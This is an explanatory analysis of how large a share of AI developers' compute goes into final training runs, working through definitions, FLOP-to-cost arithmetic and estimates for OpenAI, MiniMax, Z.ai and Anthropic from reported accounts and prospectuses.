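# How much of an AI company's computing power goes into its largest training runs

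## What the share measures

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, depend on very large numbers of specialised chips. Compute is the computing work that these chips do or could do. Companies use part of it to answer customers' chatbot queries and the rest to run experiments and train the models they release. How a company divides its compute affects what a new model costs to develop and how fast later models are likely to improve. It also matters for laws that place duties on developers who use more than a certain amount of compute for training.

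Denain and Wu (2026) argue that the common division of computing power into training and inference (running a trained model) is too simple. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, they attribute only about 10% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and development compute to the training runs that produced its released models. This share would change, sometimes several-fold, if it measured something other than money, covered a different period, or included compute outside research and development.

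### From first experiment to released model

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI developed Olmo 3, a family of openly published language models, in the usual order of stages. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the compute used in each one.

Long before training a model at full size, a team runs many smaller experiments to compare settings and mixtures of data. It also runs ablations, which remove one ingredient to see how much worse the result gets. Some runs fail. The team also uses existing models to write synthetic data, which is text the new model will learn from. The Olmo 3 team did this on a separate supercomputer, which it also used to filter out practice problems that the model already solved too often to learn much from.

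Next, in pretraining, a program feeds the model a huge body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). It adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model predicts the next token better. Olmo 3's developers then trained the model on more carefully chosen data, and after that on long documents. The last stage, post-training, began with fine-tuning on worked examples, followed by preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. In the final step, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the attempts, and training makes the successful kind more likely. The institute then released the models, after which they used compute only when somebody ran them.

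Reinforcement learning blurs the line between training and inference, because most of its compute is inference. One group of chips generates the model's attempts at tasks, and another updates its parameters. Morrison and colleagues report that for Olmo 3, the chips updating the parameters sat idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for attempts. A company therefore runs inference during training as well as for its customers and staff.

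The final training run is the training that directly produced a released model, including post-training. Denain and Wu use the term this way, and they count a base model only once if the company also released a fine-tuned version. Their estimate builds on Epoch AI's earlier one for OpenAI, which also excluded "derisking runs", the trial runs that prepare for the final run. Development compute is the total used for final runs, experiments, data generation and unreleased models.

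Under this definition, generating synthetic data before a final run counts as development, but generating a model's attempts during reinforcement learning counts as part of the run, although the chips do much the same work in both cases. If a company trains a very large model, never releases it, and uses its output to teach a smaller model that customers get, the large run adds nothing to the final-run share. A company's largest training run is therefore not always a final run, and a low final-run share does not rule out a very large run.

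Whether validation and evaluation count as part of a training run is a matter of convention, and the convention is not always stated alongside published totals. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), a record of the compute behind the speech model Moshi, sorts the work by research phase, from debugging and design to the training of the final models. It also splits each run into training, validation and evaluation.

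### Counting the work

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or one multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. The usual approximation, which *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies, is six FLOP per token for every active parameter, meaning every parameter that the model uses in processing that token. Two of the six go into making the prediction and four into working out how to correct it. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about

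6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

To turn this into chips and time takes two more numbers. The first is the chip's peak speed. For Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, it is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in a 16-bit number format. The second is utilisation, the fraction of that peak which does useful model arithmetic. Google introduced the measure as the ratio of the throughput a system actually reaches to the most it could reach in theory. According to Lockwood, who writes on high-performance computing, Meta reported 38% to 43% for its Llama 3.1 models. At 40%, one H100 running for one hour (a chip-hour) delivers about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful FLOP, so the example run takes

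6 × 10²⁴ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 3,600) ≈ 4.2 million chip-hours.

On 10,000 chips that is about two and a half weeks. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour it costs about $8.4 million.

Utilisation is the least reliable figure in this calculation. Halving it would double the chip-hours and money needed for the same 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and 20% is plausible. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for steady pretraining on a newer Nvidia chip, and 18% when the warm-up after restarts is included. The number format matters too. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) against the peak for the format in use. An H100's 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak, so dividing by the 8-bit peak by mistake would give 20% for the example run instead of the correct 40%.

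Chips also differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each with a peak speed about 2.3 times the H100's, equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This measures what chips could do at full speed, and Epoch AI warns that real performance can differ from the specification.

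### A share of what

The smallest sensible denominator is development compute. The next smallest is the company's total compute, which also includes inference for customers. Analysts disagree about what to include in that total. Cloud providers also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, on chips that the developers may be unable to redirect to research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) calls it debatable whether to count these chips, and estimates that the choice could change its figures for the two developers by 10% to 25%.

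A third possibility is the chips a company holds, which can mean those it owns or those it uses. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* cautions that most frontier developers (those building the most capable models) rent the chips they use rather than own them. By contrast, Google DeepMind's parent owns an enormous fleet, but rents part of it to outsiders and uses another part for things like recommendation systems. Dividing the computing power used in one of DeepMind's training runs by that of Google's whole fleet would therefore give a share far too low to describe how DeepMind works.

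The last quantity is the world's stock of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. Because chips take time to install, about 16 million were running at that date if the delay is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two.

Suppose a company used 10 billion chip-hours in a year, equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s running continuously. It used half to serve customers and half for development, including 0.5 billion chip-hours for final training runs. Its parent company has twice as many chips.

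| Denominator | Chip-hours in the year | Final-run share |
|---|---|---|
| Development compute | 5 billion | 10% |
| The company's total compute | 10 billion | 5% |
| The parent's whole fleet | 20 billion | 2.5% |
| The world's stock (16 million H100-equivalents) | 140 billion | 0.4% |

Every row describes the same company. Some published breakdowns use an even wider base. Epoch AI, for example, also divides AI companies' spending by their total operating expenses, which include salaries, so a training share on that base is not a share of compute.

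The share also depends on the unit. In the first row, the final runs used 10% of development compute, measured in chip-hours. If those runs reached 40% utilisation and the other development work only 20%, the final runs accounted for about 18% of the useful FLOP. If the company paid $3 per chip-hour for the large, tightly connected cluster that the final runs needed and $2 for everything else, they accounted for about 14% of the spending.

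Denain and Wu expect a gap of this kind, because experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, while engineers work hard to keep a final run's chips busy. Morrison and colleagues cite the same point but draw the opposite conclusion, that development would dominate even more if one counted FLOP. Denain and Wu's conclusion is better supported, because idle chips cost money and use up hours but perform no operations, so counting FLOP shrinks the experiments' share and enlarges the final run's. The size of the effect today is less clear. Reinforcement learning also has low utilisation, so the difference should narrow as it takes up more of the final run.

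Chip-hours can be compared only between similar chips. Olmo 3's synthetic data took about 4.9 million AMD chip-hours to generate, and Morrison and colleagues kept these separate from the Nvidia chip-hours used for training and experiments because the two are not comparable.

### One moment and a whole year

If a company's fleet stays the same size all year and a training run uses half of it for three months, the run's share is 50% of the chips during those months but 12.5% of the year's chip-hours (half the fleet for a quarter of the year). Both figures are correct, but the first measures how large a cluster the company can assemble, while the second measures how it allocated its computing power over the year.

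Fleets are not constant, however. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that one leading developer's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Let the fleet grow fourfold at a steady percentage rate, and let the run keep half of it throughout the first quarter. With growth of this kind, the chip-hours available in any period are proportional to the amount by which the fleet grew in that period. Starting from 1, the fleet reaches √2, or about 1.41, after three months and 4 at the end of the year. So the share is

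½ × (1.41 − 1) ÷ (4 − 1) ≈ 6.9%.

If the same run had filled the last quarter, when the fleet was much bigger, the share would have been 19.5%. The momentary share is 50% in all three cases.

A training run can also easily start in one accounting period and end in the next, though it will rarely occupy chips all year, since Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months. Models come out some time after the company has paid for the compute, so Denain and Wu compare a year's spending with the models released over a year that starts one quarter later. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but one big model released just before or after the cutoff can change the result a good deal.

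Forecasters often work with average shares over a period. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, estimates the size of an imagined leading company's training runs by multiplying the world's stock of chips by the company's share of that stock and the share of its compute devoted to training, over the months each run lasts. For the first run, from October 2024 to May 2025, the inputs were 10 million H100-equivalents, 6% and 40%, giving a total of about 10²⁷ FLOP. The 40% covers pretraining and post-training in general, whether or not a given run ended in a released model, as a share of all the company's compute, including compute used to serve customers. It is therefore not a final-run share and is not directly comparable to the 10% for OpenAI.

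### Why companies rarely publish it

To calculate the share, an outsider needs to know how much compute a company used for its largest training runs and how much it used in total, and companies tend to disclose neither. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers, lists training compute among the subjects on which they are most opaque. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the new edition also added indicators and companies, so the two scores may not be directly comparable. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes the whole industry as "systemically opaque" about training compute and notes that Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question about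 training compute, also cautions that the exact figures are often proprietary.

Companies probably withhold these figures for commercial reasons. A rival who knows a run's FLOP can estimate its cost, using the arithmetic above, and guess at the model's size. Knowing the share as well would let the rival estimate how much the company spends looking for ideas. If most of the spending is exploration, as Denain and Wu observe, a competitor who learns what worked could copy the result for a fraction of the original cost, so the company has good reason to keep quiet about its research.

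The share may also depend on how companies keep their accounts. A run counts as "final" only once the company decides to release the resulting model, and company accounts may not make the same distinction. Reports on OpenAI's 2024 spending listed training compute and research compute separately, but Epoch AI could not determine how the company distinguished them, so it combined the two.

Outsiders therefore have to estimate the share from partial evidence. Leaked investor documents and stock-exchange prospectuses show how much a company spent in a year, and analysts subtract the estimated cost of its released models. Companies occasionally describe part of how they allocate their computing power. Developers of open models sometimes publish the chip-hours used for a single model family, including experiments. This is the most direct evidence available, but these developers have far less compute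 than the leading companies. Chip sales, satellite images and power capacity indicate how many chips a company could be running at a given date, but reveal very little about how it uses them. Economic theory can suggest whether a sensible company would choose a low share, but it can't be used to measure the share.

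## Estimates from spending figures: OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai

Researchers at Epoch AI have estimated the final-run share for OpenAI and two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. They divided the estimated cost of each company's final training runs by its reported spending on development compute.

### OpenAI's compute bill in 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI shared financial documents with investors, and journalists saw them. Based on reports in The Information and The New York Times, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, $1.8 billion on inference, and $1 billion on research compute amortised over "multiple years". All of this money went to renting compute. OpenAI owned very few AI chips in 2024, so its cloud bills cover practically all the compute it used.

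Amortising a cost means spreading it over the accounts of several years. The reports did not give the number of years, so Epoch AI assumed two. On that assumption, the $1 billion in the 2024 accounts is half of the $2 billion OpenAI spent on research compute that year, and the other half falls in the 2025 accounts. Adding the $3 billion for training brings the total for development compute to $5 billion.

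### What GPT-4.5 cost

Epoch AI next estimated the cost of the final runs behind the models that OpenAI released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025. GPT-4.5, a large language model released in February 2025, was by far the most expensive. Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster (the linked group of chips) that trained GPT-4.5 than about its training FLOP, so it multiplied the number of chips by the hours they ran and the hourly rent per chip.

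| Input | Low (10th percentile) | High (90th percentile) | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,200 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 | 122 |
| Rent per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | $2.12 |

The range for the chips draws on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and on a third party's estimate. The run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. The last column, the square root of low times high, is the natural middle when a guess is as likely to be twice too big as twice too small. It gives

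63,200 chips × 122 days × 24 hours ≈ 185 million chip-hours,

and at $2.12 each these cost about $0.39 billion.

The run would cost $130 million if all three inputs were at their low values and $1.2 billion if all three were at their high values, but they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and each input follows a lognormal distribution, there is an 80% chance that the cost lies between roughly $205 million and $750 million. GPT-4.5 alone would then account for 4% to 15% of the $5 billion.

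For the other models, Epoch AI estimated FLOP and converted them into dollars using standard assumptions about utilisation and chip rental prices. The table uses the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, converted at 40% utilisation and $2.12 per chip-hour.

| Model | Epoch AI's range | Cost at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1–5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $33 million |
| GPT-4o mini | 10²⁴–10²⁵ FLOP | $5 million |
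| Sora Turbo, a video generator | 10²⁴–10²⁶ FLOP | $15 million |
| Reasoning models (o1, o3-mini and others) | 1–30% of the compute of their base models | $2 million |
| Updates of GPT-4o and similar models | 1–100% of GPT-4o's compute | $3 million |

These add up to about $58 million, bringing the total for all final runs to $450 million, or 9% of development compute. Epoch AI's own result is 9.6%, or about $480 million. A small gap is expected because adding midpoints understates the total when the ranges are very wide. Sora Turbo, for example, would cost between $1.5 million and $150 million, so its average cost over that range is well above the $15 million midpoint.

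GPT-4.5 makes up nearly nine-tenths of the $450 million. The estimate for OpenAI is therefore very largely an estimate of what one run cost.

### How far the 10% could move

The amortisation period turns out to matter rather little. With final runs at $480 million, the share changes as follows:

| What the final runs are divided by | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute only, without research | $3 billion | 16% |
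| Development compute, research amortised over one year | $4 billion | 12% |
| Development compute, research amortised over two years | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Development compute, research amortised over three years | $6 billion | 8% |
| Total compute, including inference | $6.8 billion | 7% |

Epoch AI also doesn't account for the possibility that OpenAI amortised its research compute in 2023 too. If it did, part of the $1 billion in the 2024 accounts would be spending from 2023. New research spending in 2024 would then be less than $2 billion, and the share would be between 9.6% and 12%.

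The bottom row is less certain because reports of OpenAI's inference costs disagree. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) cites a report of $2.4 billion for inference and hosting in 2024. Zitron, who writes a newsletter on the technology industry, gives a much higher figure in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, based on documents that put OpenAI's inference on Microsoft's cloud alone at $3.77 billion. Using that figure lowers the final runs' share of all compute to 5.5%. Storyboard18's *Leaked papers reveal scale of OpenAI’s payments to Microsoft* mentions earlier reports of a lower total, about $5.6 billion for all compute in 2024, which would make the share 8.6%. That total is close to the sum of the three reported items if research compute stays at its amortised $1 billion.

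The investor documents were also weak evidence because their fourth-quarter figures were projections. Epoch AI considered them roughly right because OpenAI had about $3.7 billion of revenue and was making heavy losses. In June 2026, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) allowed a better check by publishing lines from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times had independently verified. OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024, including salaries and share awards. Development compute of $5 billion would leave $2.8 billion of that for staff and everything else, which seems plausible. The audited figure also puts a lower limit on the share that went to final runs. Even if OpenAI had spent the entire $7.81 billion on compute, final runs costing $480 million would make up 6% of it.

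The projections for inference were less accurate. OpenAI's cost of revenue, the direct cost of serving customers, was $2.65 billion, compared with the $1.8 billion projected for inference in the investor documents. Cost of revenue can include costs other than compute, but the difference is large.

Release timing could have changed the result far more than amortisation. GPT-4.5 came out only about a month before Epoch AI's cutoff for releases, the end of March 2025. If OpenAI had released it in April 2025 instead, the same method would have put the 2024 share at between 1% and 2%, even though the computing done in 2024 would have been the same. The cutoff probably assigns GPT-4.5's cost to the right year, because the run seems to have taken place entirely in 2024. It fits other models less well. Some of the training of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, may have taken place in 2023.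 Epoch AI also counted the version of the reasoning model o3 that OpenAI previewed in December 2024, although o3 wasn't released until the following April.

About $4.5 billion, or 90%, of OpenAI's spending on development compute went to work other than the final training runs. That is enough to pay for GPT-4.5 eleven times. Part of it could have gone into very large models that OpenAI never released, so it was not necessarily all spent on small experiments.

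A less obvious problem is that Epoch AI priced the final runs at market rents, whereas the denominator reflects what Microsoft charged. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Decoder, Microsoft credits covered much of OpenAI's training cost, while OpenAI paid for inference mostly in cash. If an hour on an H100 used up $3 of credit instead of the $2.12 assumed here, GPT-4.5 would have cost about $555 million, and the share would rise to around 12% or 13%.

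Even with these doubts, the claim that final runs took a minority of the money holds. They would have had to cost $2.5 billion to account for half of the $5 billion. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is only $1.2 billion, even with its chips, duration and rent all at the top of their ranges.

### Accounts from two Chinese developers

MiniMax and Z.ai listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. Most of their models are also public, so Denain and Wu could estimate both the cost of the final training runs and the total spending that included it.

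MiniMax's draft prospectus lists cloud bills for training under research and development. These cover training its main models, architecture experiments, large-scale evaluation and early prototypes. Bills for serving customers are listed separately, under cost of sales. MiniMax rents all of its research compute, so the training bills are very close to development compute as defined here, and there is no need to estimate an amortisation schedule. The split between training and serving still involves some judgement, because MiniMax moves chips between the two through a shared system and has to decide which use to charge.

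Denain and Wu costed each final run with the usual steps from FLOP to chip-hours to dollars, written as one formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × rent per chip-hour

They used a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the 16-bit figure for the H800. This chip has the same rated peak speed as the H100 but less bandwidth to memory and to other chips, so they assumed a rather low utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining and fine-tuning. They used the same rental price range as for OpenAI, $1.50 to $3.

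The estimated cost of a run depends a good deal on the assumed utilisation and price per chip-hour. The run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the previous section cost $8.4 million at 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. It would cost about $7 million at 35% and $1.50, about $34 million at 15% and $3, and about $16 million at the midpoints.

Denain and Wu used a different peak speed only for the language model M2, which MiniMax trained in an 8-bit format. They used 1.513 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is about one and a half times the 16-bit peak, whereas the H100's 8-bit peak is double its 16-bit peak. If the H800 also matches the H100 in 8-bit, their cost estimate for M2 is about 30% too high.

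They estimated the uncertainty in each company's total with a Monte Carlo simulation. A program drew values for utilisation, rent and any undisclosed FLOP counts from the range considered plausible for each, calculated the total, and repeated this 50,000 times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. In each draw they used the same utilisation and rent for all of a company's models, reasoning that these depend mostly on the market and the period. This makes the intervals wider, because an error that all the models share doesn't cancel out when their costs are added. Using the same value for every model is sensible for rent but more debatable for utilisation, since a video model and a language model may not keep chips equally busy.

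The article gives two ranges for utilisation during reinforcement learning: 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. Their geometric midpoints are about 10% and 3%, so a given amount of reinforcement learning costs about three times as much under the appendix's range. For a run that spends a tenth of its FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total cost would be about 44% higher, which would raise a 12% share to 17%. Denain and Wu more likely used the appendix's range, since the appendix describes the simulation itself, but the article doesn't specify which one they used.

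### The results, and one video model

Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's spending on development compute and 12.3% of Z.ai's, compared with OpenAI's 9.6%. They conclude that the earlier finding for OpenAI was "not a fluke".

MiniMax's figure depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a model that generates video. MiniMax did not disclose its training compute. Denain and Wu estimate that the run cost $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million, a tenfold range. That is about 40% of their estimate for all of MiniMax's final runs. In support, they point out that Hailuo brought in 32.7% of the company's 2025 revenue and that companies tend to spend more on training commercially important models. This is weak evidence, because a model can sell well without having been expensive to train.

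Leaving out the Hailuo family reduces MiniMax's share to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. Denain and Wu treat this as a lower bound because they removed Hailuo's final runs but could not remove the experiments behind them from the denominator. Adding Hailuo 02 back raises the share to about 15% if it cost $5 million, or about 41% if it cost $51 million.

MiniMax's interval without Hailuo extends about a factor of two in each direction, which is roughly what the ranges for utilisation and rent produce on their own. It therefore also gives an idea of the method's general uncertainty. The same factor would put Z.ai's share between about 6% and 25%. A rough calculation for MiniMax with Hailuo included gives about 10% to 50%. A majority share would therefore be surprising for Z.ai, but it is only just outside the range for MiniMax.

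The errors are too large to rank the three companies with any confidence. Denain and Wu considered whether developers behind the frontier need fewer experiments and so have higher shares. MiniMax's estimate fits this idea but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu rightly call the evidence inconclusive. The two Chinese estimates are also not independent. If utilisation at both companies was lower than Denain and Wu assumed, both shares are too low.

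### Checking the denominators

The periods in the prospectuses don't match calendar years. For MiniMax, Denain and Wu used spending from October 2024 to September 2025, and they give the amount as $141 million. MiniMax's accounts don't support that figure. The company reports $140.6 million of cloud bills for training in the whole of 2024, $103.1 million in the first nine months of 2024, and $142.4 million in the first nine months of 2025. The right total is therefore

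140.6 − 103.1 + 142.4 = $179.9 million.

The $141 million is evidently the figure for calendar 2024. The mistake is probably only in the article's text, because the percentages fit $180 million better. Removing Hailuo lowers the share by 10.4 percentage points, and the $18 million for Hailuo 02 is 10% of $180 million but almost 13% of $141 million. If Denain and Wu did divide by $141 million, the correct share for MiniMax is closer to 18% than 22.6%.

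Z.ai's total may have a similar problem. Denain and Wu put its development compute at $216 million for the twelve months to June 2025, converted from yuan. In a separate breakdown that cites Z.ai's prospectus, Epoch AI lists $183 million for the first half of 2025 alone. If both are right, Z.ai spent only $33 million in the second half of 2024 and then more than five times as much in the next six months. That is possible, but the $216 million may again be a figure for calendar 2024. If it is, and if half of it was spent in the second half of that year, the total for the twelve months to June 2025 would be about $290 million. The corrected share would then be 9%, if the 12.3% was calculated from $216 million.

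Z.ai's figure is also incomplete because it covers only the fees the company paid to outside providers for computing used in research and development. Z.ai also owns and leases some equipment, and its prospectus does not separately report the research done on it. Denain and Wu think most of the company's research ran on outside services. Including whatever is missing would make the denominator larger and the share smaller.

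The prospectuses also give the companies' spending on inference, so the final runs can be compared with all compute. MiniMax spent about $46 million on inference over the same twelve months. For Z.ai, the table uses the proportions from the first half of 2025, when the company spent $9 million on inference and $183 million on development.

| Company | Period of spending | Share of development compute | Share of total compute |
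|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 9.6% | 7% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | 22.6% | 18% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | 12.3% | 12% |

The choice of denominator hardly affects Z.ai's share, because Z.ai spent so little on serving customers. It matters more for OpenAI, which had a large business to serve.

### Why these are not shares of FLOP

If experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, as Denain and Wu expect, the final runs' share of FLOP is larger than their share of spending. How much larger is hard to establish, because analysts know roughly how many FLOP went into a released model, but companies record development compute in dollars. Converting both to dollars requires an assumption about the utilisation of final runs. Converting both to FLOP would also require the utilisation of everything else, including failed jobs and chips that sat idle between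 experiments, and none of the three companies publishes that figure.

A hypothetical example shows what could be at stake. Let s be the final runs' share of spending, and let k be the ratio of their utilisation to that of other development work. If all the chips cost the same per hour, the share of FLOP is

k × s ÷ (k × s + 1 − s).

With k = 2, OpenAI's 9.6% share of spending becomes about 18% of FLOP, Z.ai's 12.3% becomes 22% and MiniMax's 22.6% becomes 37%. All three are still less than half, but applying OpenAI's spending share directly to its total FLOP would underestimate the FLOP used in its final runs by nearly half. If reinforcement learning made up much of a final run, and its utilisation were as low as the appendix's range implies, k could fall below 1, which would make the share of FLOP smaller than the share of spending.

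### OpenAI in 2025

OpenAI's spending more than doubled in 2025. Zitron's account of the audited figures also shows how much of each line item went to Microsoft, OpenAI's main cloud provider.

| Line in the accounts | 2024 | 2025 | Paid to Microsoft in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion | $10.59 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion | $6.05 billion |
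| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion | $0.53 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion | $0.04 billion |

TechSpot reports the same amounts for research and cost of revenue. Infobae's *OpenAI cerró 2025 con ingresos de USD 13.000 millones* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, also gives $19 billion for research and adds that the year's non-cash expenses included computing credits from Microsoft.

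The accounts don't separate compute from salaries, but they can be used to set rough limits on compute spending. Zitron takes the $10.59 billion that Microsoft received under research and development to be mostly the cost of training models. If nearly all of it was for compute, OpenAI spent about $10.6 billion on development compute, plus whatever it paid to rent research compute from other providers such as CoreWeave and Oracle. The full research line of $19.18 billion includes pay. Sevilla and colleagues cite $6 billion of share awards to OpenAI's staff in 2025 and assume that 60% of them belong to research. Subtracting that $3.6 billion leaves $15.6 billion, which still includes ordinary salaries, so compute cost less than that. If compute took the same 64% of the research line as in the 2024 estimate, it cost about $12.3 billion, which is well within these limits.

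Inference is again the more disputed figure. Sevilla and colleagues estimated about $8.8 billion for 2025 by applying a reported gross margin of 33% to revenue of $13.1 billion. The audited cost of revenue is lower, at $7.5 billion. But the documents behind Zitron's earlier article showed $8.67 billion of spending on inference on Microsoft's cloud in the first nine months of the year, more than the $6.05 billion that OpenAI recorded as cost of revenue from Microsoft for the full year.

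Accounting categories may explain part of the gap. Running a model is always inference, but whether it counts as cost of revenue depends on who benefits. When OpenAI runs a model to generate synthetic data or attempts for reinforcement learning, its cloud provider could record inference while its accountants record research. Free users may also cause confusion. Sevilla and colleagues calculate that free users accounted for 40% to 50% of inference spending in 2025, and suspect that OpenAI counted this cost as marketing in the first half of the year. But the audited accounts show only $0.53 billion of marketing spending on Microsoft's cloud, which leaves little room for that. Nobody has publicly reconciled the two sets of documents.

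If OpenAI's inference spending in 2025 was between the audited cost of revenue and Sevilla and colleagues' $8.8 billion, development accounted for 55% to 68% of its compute spending. Epoch AI describes the split as roughly even, which puts development slightly below this range but would make sense if the larger inference figures in the leaked documents are more accurate. On Epoch AI's figures, development's share was about 74% in 2024. The exact shares are less certain than the trend, which is that serving customers took up a growing part of compute spending.

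The accounts don show how much OpenAI spent on final runs in 2025. If it had spent the same $480 million as in the 2024 estimate, their share of development compute would have dropped to between 3% and 5%. To keep the share near 10%, OpenAI would have had to spend between $1.1 billion and $1.6 billion on final runs, or about three to four times what GPT-4.5 cost.

It is also hard to say how much development belongs to any one model. Sevilla and colleagues tried to work this out for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, but found no clear way to decide whether earlier reasoning models and failed experiments should count towards it. As an illustration, they took the four months between the releases of o3 and GPT-5, when they estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development. Only part of that can have gone into GPT-5's final training run, and the share is unknown.

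OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, and it may soon have to publish more about its spending. Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June and is expected to list by early 2027. A public prospectus could show how OpenAI divides compute between research and customers, as MiniMax's did. Unless OpenAI also disclosed what its individual runs cost, outsiders would still have to estimate the share spent on final training runs from the number of chips, the length of the runs and the price of renting the chips.

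## What Anthropic disclosed in 2026

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the prospectus (Form S-1) for its planned stock-market listing, which includes a figure for its total compute bill. Ten days later METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic, during which it saw internal data on training compute. Neither disclosure establishes what share of Anthropic's compute goes into final training runs, but the prospectus puts fairly firm limits on the total.

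### The compute bill

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* adds an estimated cost for serving free users and attributes at least $5.93 billion to training, research and internal use.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
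|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Cost of revenue (running Claude for paying customers) | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Upper estimate for free users | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Lower estimate for training, research and internal use | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Last amount as a share of the whole bill | 51% | 66% |

The $5.93 billion is the bill minus the cost of revenue and the highest plausible cost of free access. If free access had cost nothing, the remainder would be $6.57 billion, or 73% of the bill. The figure could be slightly higher than even that if cost of revenue includes expenses such as payment fees. A company is legally liable for false statements in a prospectus, so the totals, at least, are better evidence than the leaked projections behind the 2024 estimate for OpenAI.

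The Wall Street Journal, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, reports that Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity in 2025. If the newspaper counted the same costs as the half-year figures, Anthropic spent about $5 billion in the second half of 2025. That would mean its spending slightly more than doubled from the first half of 2025 to the second, then grew by another 80% in the first half of 2026.

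Anthropic's compute spending also rose during 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that the company earned $2.08 in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter, and the newsletter Understanding AI puts that quarter's revenue at $11.6 billion. Together, these figures imply compute spending of about $5.6 billion in the second quarter, which leaves about $3.4 billion of the first-half total for the first quarter. A training run that cost $500 million would have been 15% of compute spending in the first quarter but 9% in the second.

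By the press-based estimates, the share of OpenAI's compute spending that went to development fell from about 74% in 2024 to between 55% and 68% in 2025. At Anthropic, the share left after serving customers rose from about half to about two-thirds in a year. The two companies' categories don't match exactly, since Anthropic's figure includes all internal use of Claude, but this is unlikely to explain the opposite trends.

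Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold between the two half-years, while the cost of serving customers grew only 2.3-fold. Efficiency probably explains some of the gap, but Anthropic also says customers wanted more compute than it had. Tom's Hardware infers that this shortage held serving costs down. If so, the 66% share partly reflects the shortage and could fall as new capacity arrives.

Tom's Hardware counts roughly $800 billion in compute contracts signed by Anthropic, some running as late as 2036. One of them, with SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers the full capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Six months at that rate would cost more than twice what Anthropic spent on all compute in the first half of 2026, although Anthropic can cancel the contract at 90 days' notice once an initial period ends in early 2027. The share of compute spending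 that goes to final training runs will fall unless the cost of those runs rises as quickly as total spending.

### Why the bill doesn't reveal the final-run share

Final runs cannot have cost more than Anthropic's total compute spending outside cost of revenue, which was at least $6.57 billion. The prospectus gives no useful lower limit, because a company that spent $100 million on final runs and $5.8 billion on experiments could report the same totals as one that spent most of the money on a single run.

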